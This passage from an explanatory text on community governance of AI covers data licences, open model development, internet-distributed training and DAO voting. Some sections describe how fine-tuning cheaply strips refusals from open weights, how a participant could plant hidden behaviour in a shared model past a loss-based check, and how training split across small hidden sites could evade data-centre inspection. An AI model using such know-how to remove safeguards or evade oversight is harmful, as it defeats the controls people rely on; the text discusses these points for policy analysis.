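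Te Hiku could leave the volunteer's recordings out of the next version of its model, since it holds both. A company that had trained on a downloaded copy would have little reason to do so unless required by law or contract. Federated learning doesn't solve this either, because a clinic that drops out keeps its records but the shared model already includes its earlier updates.

The power to refuse therefore matters mainly before training, and more when people use it together. Nobody would have noticed if one of the 99,724 English speakers had stayed away from Common Voice, but if the 267 Scottish speakers had refused as a group, a developer would have had to negotiate with them or look for Scottish voices elsewhere.

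A community must also be able to enforce its refusal, which it can do only if the law requires permission, the community finds out about the use, and somebody can afford a lawsuit. In the European Union, companies may train on any work they can lawfully access unless its owner has opted out in a machine-readable form, and academic researchers may ignore the opt-out. Tarkowski and Warso warn that "share-alike" clauses, which require people who build on a work to share the result on the same terms, might not apply to models.

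### What courts and new licences could change

Two European courts reached different conclusions in November 2025 on whether a model contains the works it was trained on. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London ruled that an image generator was not an infringing copy of its training photographs, because its weights didn't store them. A week later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics, because they had memorised them and could reproduce them. The Munich reasoning helps songwriters more than it would help Te Hiku's volunteers, because a speech recogniser is unlikely to reproduce anyone's recording.

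In the United States, a federal judge ruled in *Bartz v Anthropic* in June 2025 that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, even without the authors' permission, but had no right to build a library of pirated ones. In a later settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to withdraw any model. If other courts follow this reasoning, how a company obtained the data will matter more than whether the people it came from objected to training. That would favour communities that control access to their data, as Te Hiku and MIDATA do, over those that publish it and rely on a licence. None of the three cases tested a community licence.

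The Sharing Shift, a project of the Open Knowledge Foundation and a French research centre, aims to make such licences enforceable. It plans to develop and test licences and technical standards, and to support them with strategic lawsuits. One of its founding research papers proposes combining open licences with a data trust, which could make going to court more affordable because one trustee could sue on behalf of thousands of contributors. So far the project has mostly published research and policy papers, and it has not yet shown that a company will obey its terms.

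In *The AI Commons Licence*, Lenartowicz proposes putting the conditions in the contracts under which companies sell and run AI systems instead. A buyer could combine six kinds of clause, which cover sharing the gains, disclosing how the system performs, reporting its energy use, guaranteeing access, giving back to the commons it draws on, and giving affected people a right to intervene.

In one example, a housing association buys security cameras that can recognise faces. Under the contract, a residents' board decides whether to turn on facial recognition, how long to keep the footage and whether to share it with the police. After a serious incident, the board can demand an outside review and have specific features temporarily turned off.

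Contracts like this would still work after training, because the customer can threaten to stop paying. They wouldn't help people whose data a company has already used and who aren't its customers. The supplier also has to agree to the clauses, and a large buyer can insist on them more easily than the residents of a single block of flats can. Lenartowicz is still looking for projects willing to try them.

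## Building AI models in the open and with public money

Te Hiku Media runs its speech recogniser on behalf of five Māori tribes, so a community controls it, and outsiders can use it only on Te Hiku's terms. The Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone download its V4-Pro model, which people usually call open, but nobody outside DeepSeek has a say in what goes into the next one.

### Three meanings of "open"

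Sometimes "open" means only that people can download a model's weights. They can run the model on their own machines and alter their copy, but they can't see how the developer made it. In *The World Is Something We Make*, Recht (2026) compares this to receiving a finished program without its source code, which free-software developers wouldn't call open.

Under open development, the developer also publishes the data, code, experiments and training logs, so that others can check or repeat the work. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, developed its Olmo 3 7B model this way. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google engineers retrained the model from scratch on a different kind of chip and matched the original's performance on text that neither model had seen in training.

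Neither building a model in the open nor funding it with public money gives outsiders a vote. When a community governs a model, the people who use it or contribute to it decide what it learns from and how it behaves, and they can change the rules for making those decisions. A community can govern a model this way without publishing anything.

Open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, are common. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026 they made up eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Seven of those eight were Chinese. The report also compares sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

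Open development is much rarer. Recht knows of only two initiatives committed to it, Ai2 and the Marin project, which began at Stanford University. This count omits Apertus, a Swiss model that also comes with its data and training code. Community governance is rarer still. BLOOM, the best-known large language model that came close to it, dates from 2022.

| Model | What outsiders can get | Who decided what went into it | Who paid |
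|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Weights | The company | The company |
| BLOOM | Weights, code, logs and part of the data | Working groups of volunteer researchers | The French state, for the computing |
| Apertus | Weights, data, code | Researchers at Swiss public institutions | The Swiss public |
| Olmo 3 | Weights, data, code, logs | Ai2's researchers | Largely Paul Allen's philanthropy |
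| Marin 535B | Weights, data recipe, code, and logs during training | A team of ten at a non-profit | A foundation, for the computing |

### BLOOM and its thousand researchers

More than 1,000 researchers built BLOOM in a year-long workshop called BigScience, which the company Hugging Face coordinated. The French state gave them computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris. The final training run took nearly four months. The resulting model had 176 billion parameters (weights) and could write in 46 human languages.

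The participants split into working groups, some of which had real power. Any three participants fluent in a language could add it to the list of languages, provided they also chose the sources and guided how the text was processed. This is close to Ostrom's principle that what people get should be in proportion to what they put in. But a language with millions of speakers could not be added this way if fewer than three of them were in the workshop.

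Collecting text in one language is the kind of separate, medium-sized job that Benkler thought volunteers could do well. A small group of engineers ran the model's training, which was a single job on 384 chips that had to work together for months.

BigScience also wrote its own licence for BLOOM, which prohibits uses such as giving medical advice. To enforce it, BigScience would have had to find out what strangers were doing with their copies. Participants had shared the decisions about BLOOM, but the workshop ended soon after the release without creating a commons that could look after the model. No permanent body remained to watch for violations or train a successor, so BLOOM went out of date within a couple of years.

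### Public computers

Researchers at ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the Apertus model in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer, and left out web pages whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, even if older archives already contained those pages. They also wrote a charter for the model's behaviour, based partly on Swiss constitutional values.

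Swiss taxpayers paid for Alps, but the researchers made these decisions. A citizen who disliked the charter had no vote on the official version of Apertus, though she could download the model and train a different version if she had the skill and the hardware.

EuroHPC, which the European Union runs with more than 30 countries, buys supercomputers and lets researchers and companies apply for time on them. Reviewers pick the best proposals, and each winner gets a fixed number of hours. EuroLLM, a family of models that covers all the EU's official languages, was built with one such grant on a machine in Barcelona.

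The reviewers who allocate public computers choose which team can train a model, and that team then makes nearly all the later decisions. The easiest time for a government to insist that users have a say in the model would be when the team applies for the computers, because the team will need the government much less once it has the trained weights. The government could, for instance, require applicants to publish their data or to let a panel of users approve the model's rules of behaviour.

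Current AI is a grant-making non-profit that began at a summit in France in early 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* that the French government contributed €100 million and that total commitments have passed $400 million. The organisation hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years for a free "public option" in AI. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, says the backers are funders, not investors, so they don't expect a return. But they include Google DeepMind and Salesforce, which sell the kind of AI that Current AI wants to offer an alternative to.

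### Is Ai2 giving up on Olmo?

Ai2's Olmo models are the best example of what open development offers beyond downloadable weights. *Open by design* (Ai2, 2026) estimates that exploratory work can take up 82 per cent of a training effort. In that case, a developer that publishes only weights shares the product of the other 18 per cent, and other laboratories have to repeat the failed experiments.

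This kind of work needs patient funders. Ai2 depends heavily on the Fund for Science and Technology, which comes from the fortune of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. GeekWire reported that people familiar with the fund expect it to favour practical uses of AI over building open models, and that several of Ai2's leading model builders have left for Microsoft. The fund replied that Ai2's mission hadn't changed and that its own strategy was still under development.

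Reports in June 2026 that Ai2 was ending its series of Olmo models trained from scratch fitted this picture, but Ai2's later announcements don't. On 1 October it released new training software, which Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, calls one of the core systems behind "the next generation of Olmo". On 30 November it released Olmicro, five small models with checkpoints (copies saved during training), code and logs. Ai2 has therefore not stopped training open models. But the largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the largest Olmo 3, so it is weak evidence that Ai2 will train another large model.

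The US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia have promised Ai2 $152 million for this work over five years, about half from each. GeekWire reports that the institute's leadership changes don't affect that commitment.

### Marin's run in public

In August 2026 Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters, about 23 billion of which are used for each token (a word or part of a word). Anyone could follow the run on a public dashboard, and read and comment on the plans on GitHub. The team also published a forecast of how well the finished model would predict text, so a failure would have been hard to hide.

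In the *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) names the people who made the main decisions. Larry Dial led the design and wrote the final specification. Will Held found most of the training text, ran the experiments that set the mixture, and built the tests that showed whether the recipe was working. Hall, who started the project with Percy Liang, missed the preparations because he was on holiday and then ill.

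The people who choose a model's tests have a large say in what it is trained on. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how a team sorted the text from 152 open datasets into 200 groups by topic and quality. The team then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments with different mixtures of these groups and fitted a formula that predicts test scores from the mixture. It used the formula to guide how often to include each group in the large model's training data. If the tests covered only mathematics and programming, such a formula would tend to favour textbooks and code over poetry.

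The donor also influenced the design, though only indirectly. A foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori paid for the computing. Dial (2026) recounts in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the team got 768 Nvidia chips in mid-July and wanted the best model it could make by December. That left about 25 days to prepare, 80 to train and 15 in reserve. Every week the team asked whether another week of tuning was worth the delay, and it preferred designs that had already worked in its earlier runs.

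Training on the main body of text finished on 5 November, ahead of the planned date of 1 December. Hall had reported in early September that the run was in line with the forecast at that point. Two earlier Marin runs had ended within 1 per cent of their forecasts. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the team based the new forecast on runs 300 times smaller. The team planned to keep improving the model during training, so it treated the forecast as a minimum. This makes the forecast a less demanding test, because a better score could reflect either accurate prediction or later improvements.

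Open Athena, the non-profit that published the announcement, employs all of Marin's full-time engineers. Outsiders can learn about a decision while there is still time to change it, which hardly any AI company allows. They can point out a mistake or suggest an experiment, but the team decides whether to act on it. In this respect Marin resembles Linux more than Debian. Outsiders could fork the project, since the code and the data recipe are public, but they would need 768 chips to train the model themselves.

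Marin and Ai2 rely on computing that Nvidia or its chief executive helped pay for. Nvidia sells more chips when more people train models, so their interests align for now. Recht calls the two projects "vastly under-resourced" and thinks computing power is harder to find than people or data. He wants a large collaboration to pool idle machines. One group has already trained a model, Covenant-72B, on computers scattered across the internet.

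### How far behind open models are

On 1 September 2026, the best open-weight model scored three points below the best closed one on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60 per cent as much. On the research group Epoch AI's index, the gap was five points. Epoch puts the average gap at eight points, or about four months, so five points would be roughly two and a half months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, collected these figures and notes that the gap changes with every round of releases.

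Mozilla also used data on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles about every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^(4.4/5.5)) as long as open models can. When the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open one can manage a task of about seven hours.

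Some differences between open and closed models are larger than the average. In a test where experts graded professional work, the closed model Claude Fable 5 led the open model K3 by 92 Elo points, which means the graders would prefer the closed model's work about 63 per cent of the time. In another test, models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens. Google's closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro got 89 per cent right, and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro got 41 per cent.

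These comparisons cover models with downloadable weights, and openly developed models are further behind. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, puts Marin's 67-billion-parameter Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Snowball is even further behind the overall leader, since the strongest open-weight models are usually much larger.

Having a model's weights doesn't guarantee that people can use them. In a survey for Mozilla, 79 per cent of developers used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, but the open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla blames poor tools, but developers complained most often about the cost of computing.

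### Should developers release the weights?

A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off the users responsible. In 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, were using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and it closed the hackers' accounts. This shows that closed models can be misused too. But if the hackers had used a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer wouldn't have seen the attack and couldn't have stopped it.

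Developers can't recall weights after they publish them. If DeepSeek found a serious danger in V4-Pro, it could take down the download page, but existing copies would still work. People can also remove the safeguards. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests from a fairly small number of examples near the end of training, and a short period of further training can cheaply undo this. One careless or malicious holder is enough to cause harm, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

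The clearest harm so far comes from image generators that offenders have downloaded and adapted to make sexual images of children. These run on private computers, where no company can block the request.

The evidence on weapons is less direct. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The copy did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold, and was at most slightly better in biology than other open models. That was a good reason to release gpt-oss, but it doesn't show that later models will be safe to release. If open models follow closed ones by about four months, that is how long the world has to prepare after a closed model gains a dangerous ability and before open models have it too.

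Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In 2025 researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered text related to biological weapons out of a small model's training data. The model then withstood 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than ordinary safeguards survive. But it could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, and a well-equipped attacker could train it for longer.

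Supporters of open release cite how people use the models. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, with no signal. Ai2 lists independent researchers who used its published models and data to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge. They could look for causes in the training data, which is very hard to do with a closed model.

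People who hold a copy also depend less on the developer. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. When prices rise, customers of an open-weight model can move to another company that hosts the same weights or run the model themselves, while customers of a closed model have to pay the new price or switch models. If the housing cooperative ran its own copy of the model that ranks repairs, the supplier couldn't change the ranking with an update.

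Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* describes a framework for judging the safety of a whole system, including its filters and human supervisors, rather than the weights alone. This makes sense for a hospital that runs a model behind its own checks. It is less reassuring when someone wants to do harm, because that person chooses the rest of the system and will leave out the filters.

Much of the dispute arises because people have different models in mind. A cassava model on a phone wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, and most of the benefits above don't require the strongest model. Holding back only the most capable models would preserve many of these benefits, but it would also leave those models with a few companies, which is what people who fear coups worry about most. Developers could instead give the weights to several independent institutions and require most of them to agree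 before anyone put the model to a new use, though a thief could steal the weights by breaking into just one of them.

The US government had mostly favoured open weights. In 2024 the Commerce Department advised monitoring the risks instead of restricting releases, and the White House's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to publish their models' weights. Restrictions came up for debate again in the summer of 2026. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes that Washington "debated a ban and declined it" in the same few weeks that a major American laboratory resumed releasing weights.

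A ban on American releases would have covered only part of the supply of open-weight models, since most of the popular ones are Chinese and their weights are already on computers around the world. A ban on using the Chinese models would have been hard to enforce on private machines. Universities and non-profits such as Ai2 and Marin, which publish the most about how they build their models, would have been the most likely to obey either ban.

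## Training a model over the internet

Few outsiders have the 768 chips needed to repeat Marin's largest training run. Several companies are trying to get round this by linking computers that belong to different people in different places. If this method could train the strongest models, a group without a giant data centre could build such a model, and governments could no longer keep track of AI just by watching giant data centres.

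### Why the chips usually sit side by side

Developers train a model in many small steps. At each step, the machines split a batch of text between them, and each works out how to change every weight so that the model predicts that machine's part of the text better. Engineers call this list of changes a gradient. The machines average their gradients, adjust their copies of the model in the same way, and start on the next batch. Every machine has to send and receive one number per weight at every step, and the cables inside a data centre are fast enough for this.

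Home internet connections are far too slow to exchange a large model's gradients at every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes the example of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and needed about 235,000 steps. At 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed, sending and receiving one gradient would take about eight days. Doing this for every step would take about 5,000 years, and the chips would be idle for nearly all of that time.

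### Sending less, less often

The obvious remedy is to average less often. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites averaged their results. The method is a variant of the federated learning that clinics use to train a shared model while keeping records private, but its aim is to save bandwidth. With eight sites, the Google DeepMind team matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, which would cut the 5,000 years to about ten.

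Ten years is still too long, so the messages have to shrink as well. SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) present in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, does both. One round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Site *r* trains alone for *H* steps on its own text and ends with weights θᵣ. Its change is Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
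3. The site adds 95 per cent of whatever it left unsent in earlier rounds: eᵣ ← 0.95eᵣ + Δᵣ.
4. It picks out the largest few per cent of the values in eᵣ, rounds each to one of four levels, and sends them. It keeps the remainder for the next round.
5. Every site averages all the messages, multiplies the average by a fixed step size, and subtracts the result from θ. The next round starts from there.

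The third step keeps small but steady changes from getting lost. Suppose a value must exceed 0.1 to be among the largest, and one weight keeps changing by 0.04 a round. The stored total is 0.04 after one round, 0.078 after two and 0.114 after three, when the site sends it.

DiLoCo uses momentum instead of such a store, so the merged model keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds. When Sarfi and colleagues simply added compression to DiLoCo, the results were poor, probably because momentum kept pushing the same few large values. They found that the store of unsent changes has much the same effect as momentum, so SparseLoCo doesn't need momentum. Sending a well-chosen fraction of the changes then works better than sending all of them.

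### What it costs in quality

Sarfi and colleagues trained a small model, with 512 million weights, in several ways, each time using eight sites and the same amount of text. Each total below is the size of each message multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Exchanges | Size of each message | Total sent per site | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2,445 | 1.02 GB | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
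| DiLoCo, every 15 steps | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, every 15 steps | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. A loss of 2.69 means that the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 14.7 equally likely ones. At 2.70 the figure is 14.9, and at 2.76 it is 15.8. SparseLoCo therefore produced a model that predicts text almost as well as one trained the ordinary way, while sending almost 900 times less data.

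Training becomes less efficient with more sites and longer gaps between exchanges. When sites shared their changes only every 50 steps, SparseLoCo's best loss was 2.78 with eight sites and 2.88 with 32, while DiLoCo's was 2.81 and 2.93. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight with DiLoCo wastes a third of the computing. If the waste kept growing at the same rate, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single data centre to train an equally good model. Epoch AI calls this estimate naive, and it extrapolates a very long way from eight sites. Still, it suggests that a few large sites will usually do better than thousands of small ones.

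### The Covenant-72B run

In March 2026, the company Covenant AI reported that it had used SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Participants trained alone for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes to the weights, compressed by a factor of more than 146. The chips were computing about 94.5 per cent of the time. In INTELLECT-1, a 2024 internet training run that used DiLoCo, participants computed for 38 minutes and then waited more than eight minutes, though the model was a seventh of the size.

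Each participant in Covenant-72B needed eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips, although headlines such as *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) can suggest that thousands of home computers could do this work. One reason is that every participant has to hold a complete copy of the model in memory. Its 72 billion weights take up 144 gigabytes at 16 bits each, before counting the extra numbers that training requires, and a good gaming computer has perhaps 32 gigabytes on its graphics card.

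The number of participants was also modest. Covenant AI counted at least 70 over the whole run, but it capped each round at 20 contributors, and the average was 16.9. This meant at most 160 chips contributed at once, about a fifth as many as Marin used. Covenant AI got the figure of 70 by counting identity numbers on a blockchain. It calls this a minimum because numbers can change hands, but one owner can also hold several, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent participants.

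People with smaller machines can take part if the developers split the model so each machine holds only some of its layers. The machines then have to pass intermediate results to one another constantly. The company Pluralis compressed these results by up to 100 times and trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on a network of volunteers. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) combines this approach with SparseLoCo. Splitting suits large models quite well because, as a model gets wider, the computing grows faster than the data the machines have to pass on.

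Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises on problems and learns from its scores, is even easier to spread across many machines. Most of the work is generating attempted answers, which a machine can do with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. The company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, but it used conventional, centralised training for the larger INTELLECT-3.

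### Catching cheats

Anyone with the hardware could join the Covenant-72B run without giving a name or asking permission. The tokens participants earned on Bittensor, a blockchain network whose control is in dispute, gave them a reason to cheat. For example, someone could send random numbers or copy another participant's changes and collect the reward without training anything.

Covenant AI used a system called Gauntlet to screen the contributions. A validator, a computer that checks participants' work, measures the model's loss on a sample of text, applies one participant's changes, and measures the loss again. If the loss doesn't fall, the changes didn't help. To catch copying, Gauntlet assigns each participant specific text to train on. Unlike copied changes, honest ones should improve the model more on that text than on other text. The validator can't test everybody in every round, so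 it keeps a running rating of each participant, similar to a chess rating.

On average, 24.4 participants sent in changes each round, and Gauntlet accepted changes from 16.9 of them. Some of the rejected participants were probably honest, since there were only 20 places.

A test like Gauntlet's should catch lazy participants more reliably than saboteurs. A participant who wanted to plant a hidden behaviour in the model could send changes that also lowered the loss, and Gauntlet would probably accept them. Averaging participants' changes would dilute the sabotage, but an attacker could repeat it every round.

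### Who decided what

Benkler thought control tends to return at the step where somebody combines the contributions, and Covenant-72B fits this well. The participants supplied computing power, while Covenant AI designed the model, limited the number of contributors and set the test for whose work counted. It also selected the roughly 15 billion tokens of conversations and exercises later used to train the model into a chatbot, so it had far more influence than any participant over how the chatbot behaves.

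Participants could leave whenever they liked, but others were usually waiting to take their places, so they would have had bargaining power only if they left in large numbers. Since they worked for tokens, the arrangement resembled a market for computing with one buyer, not peer production in Benkler's sense.

A group that wanted to govern its own model could still use the same methods. Five universities with a few hundred chips each could together train a model that none could train alone, but they would have to agree on how to make decisions about the data and the model's release.

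### How large the run was

Under a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per weight per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. For Covenant-72B, that gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Covenant AI calls this the largest run of its kind in both computing and model size. The claim about size is sound, but Epoch AI had already estimated that earlier internet runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, so any lead in computing is small.

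The resulting model is respectable by the standards of a few years ago. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the chat version scored 67.4 per cent, compared with 63.1 for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023 and 67.9 for K2, a model of similar size trained in a data centre. It followed instructions better than either, but scored much lower than K2 on school mathematics problems, with 63.9 per cent compared with 79.0.

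In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing power used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the largest conventional runs, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. At that pace it would close in about five years, though Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half.

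Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long, because somebody has to supply the chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulates proteins for medical research. At its peak, it had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Bitcoin miners, who are paid, have built equipment worth about $30 billion. The same sum spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that internet training could grow a great deal but probably won't catch up this decade.

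Sarfi and colleagues still described the 72-billion-weight run as the largest of its kind when they revised their paper in late July 2026. If growth had continued at 20-fold a year, a run nearly three times as large would have appeared by then, but four months is too short to show that the trend has broken. Marin's team planned a conventional training run of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations for the model that Hall describes, five times as many as Covenant-72B used.

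However, the target may be closer than Epoch AI assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in model capabilities. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would be about 210 times as large as Covenant-72B's. If internet training kept growing 20-fold a year, it would reach that size around the end of 2027.

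A run of that size still wouldn't produce a model equivalent to Claude. Anthropic doesn't publish its data or its best methods, and training over the internet loses some efficiency to compression and delay. Kaplan's statement also covers only most Claude models, so the largest may have needed more than 10²⁶ operations.

### What this means for rules about large data centres

Many proposals for controlling AI rely on the most capable models being trained in a few enormous data centres, which governments can find and inspect. Epoch AI warns that any model small enough to train over the internet could escape such rules.

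Some rules apply to the amount of computing used in training rather than the building where it takes place. In late 2026, American politicians and companies were debating a safety law with a cutoff of 10²⁵ operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the leading models used about 100 times as much computing as the cutoff, and that the law could burden smaller developers. Covenant-72B used about 1/21 of the cutoff, so another year of 20-fold growth would bring a training run over the internet roughly up to it.

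Such a law could apply to a run like Covenant-72B wherever the chips were, because a known company designed and released the model. The run was also easy to monitor, because it was open to strangers and its participants were listed on a public blockchain. A government inspector with eight suitable chips could have joined.

A single organisation that secretly used the same methods across its own sites would be much harder to find. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 11,600 chips. Dividing them into groups of eight would mean 1,450 sites, and the lost efficiency would roughly quadruple the computing needed, according to a naive extrapolation by Epoch AI. With 20 sites, the computing needed would less than double, so about 1,000 chips at each would be enough. The largest data centres hold the equivalent of 300,000 of Nvidia's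 older H100 chips, so inspectors who looked only for data centres of that size would miss all 20 sites.

Governments could respond by inspecting smaller sites or tracking chips. Covenant-72B suggests that tracking chips could work, since even a run open to everyone depended on data-centre hardware that few companies make. Buterin's proposed chip, which would run only with the permission of three international bodies, would work the same way in a warehouse as in a giant data centre. Neither approach would do much about the millions of chips companies have already bought, unless the owners had to register them.

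Better algorithms make all of this harder, because they reduce the number of chips a secret project needs. The day after Kaplan's disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the LessWrong forum, called it "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying computing. One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the effect depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities require. He guessed that a model as strong as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ operations even with the newest methods. If he is right, inspectors have some time, but each improvement in algorithms lowers the number of chips they have to look for.

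Regulators could also limit what a model can do, regardless of how much computing was used to train it. OpenAI wants laboratories to adopt common limits, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing them partly on loss. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, during which it gains much of its skill at solving scientific problems and writing code. A limit on capability would apply equally to one data centre and to 20 hidden sites. But somebody would have to measure the model and report the result honestly, and the owner of 20 hidden sites is unlikely to do that.

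## Voting with tokens, and who really controls the network

In April 2026, Covenant AI left the Bittensor network and accused one of the network's founders of controlling it. Bittensor had paid the contributors to Covenant-72B, a model Covenant AI had reported on a month earlier. The network runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Many blockchain projects call themselves decentralised because anyone who holds their tokens can vote on how to run them. How far this spreads control depends mostly on who holds the tokens and who can act without a vote.

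### How a proposal becomes a payment

An organisation that token holders run by voting is known as a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. Suppose a member of one wants to spend 50,000 tokens from the shared treasury on computing time. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, compared nine established DAOs, where the process usually goes roughly like this:

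1. She explains the idea on a forum, where an informal poll may test support for it.
2. She submits a proposal that contains the exact payment. Many DAOs accept proposals only from people who hold or represent a minimum number of tokens, which keeps out spam but also small holders.
3. Token holders vote, usually with one vote per token. Those who don't want to study every proposal can lend their votes to a delegate.
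4. The proposal passes if enough of the votes are in favour and the turnout reaches a quorum.
5. The approved payment waits in a queue so that people can check it for mistakes or fraud.
6. A program on the blockchain makes the payment, and no treasurer can refuse.

A DAO's program carries out members' decisions automatically, unlike in Debian, where a majority can't make anyone do the work. But the program can only do this for things that happen on the blockchain, such as moving tokens or replacing its own code. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that AI models are trained elsewhere. If members voted to leave certain data out of a model, somebody would still have to do it, and nobody yet has a practical way to prove that the developers of a very large model complied.

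### The emergency keys

A vote can take weeks, which is too slow to stop a theft, so many DAOs let a small council act without one. In April 2026 hackers took about $292 million from Kelp DAO and moved part of it to Arbitrum, a network with a 12-member Security Council. Any nine members can replace Arbitrum's core software. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council added a function that let it send a transaction in the hackers' name, moved 30,765 ether (about $70 million) out of their reach, and then removed the function.

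Token holders voted on what to do with the money. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that almost 91 per cent of the voting power favoured giving it to a recovery fund. But a US court had restricted the transfer because people with earlier judgments against North Korea had a claim to the money. yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* reports that a judge later allowed a binding vote and the transfer, but the freeze would still apply to whoever received the money.

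Most people who replied on Arbitrum's forum approved of the rescue. One pointed out that the council could impersonate anyone in the same way, and several wanted published rules on when it may do so. No council member can act alone, but the other token holders only find out after the council has acted.

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) recommends such councils as a compromise between slow votes and a few all-powerful key holders. Its figures only weakly support this. Councils succeeded in 54.4 per cent of their interventions, compared with 87.8 per cent for full votes. However, the figure for votes comes from a handful of mixed cases, some of which involved recovering money after the damage was done.

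### Who votes, and who decides

Madhwal and colleagues also measured voting power in 54 DAOs on 5 October 2026. In the median DAO, the votes cast on recent proposals amounted to 4.3 per cent of all tokens. This understates turnout among people who could vote, because the total includes tokens the DAO itself holds.

Delegated votes, including those that holders had assigned to themselves, were highly concentrated. In the median DAO, the largest delegate had about 42 per cent of them and the ten largest had 98 per cent. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where the researchers could make the comparison, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone. That delegate could still lose if enough others voted against, but with turnout this low they may not. In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was larger than all the delegated votes together, so nothing could pass until holders delegated more.

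Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 DAOs with large treasuries, using data from 1 September 2025. In 39 of them, ten holders had more than half the voting power. They trace part of this to rules that DAOs adopted for good reasons:

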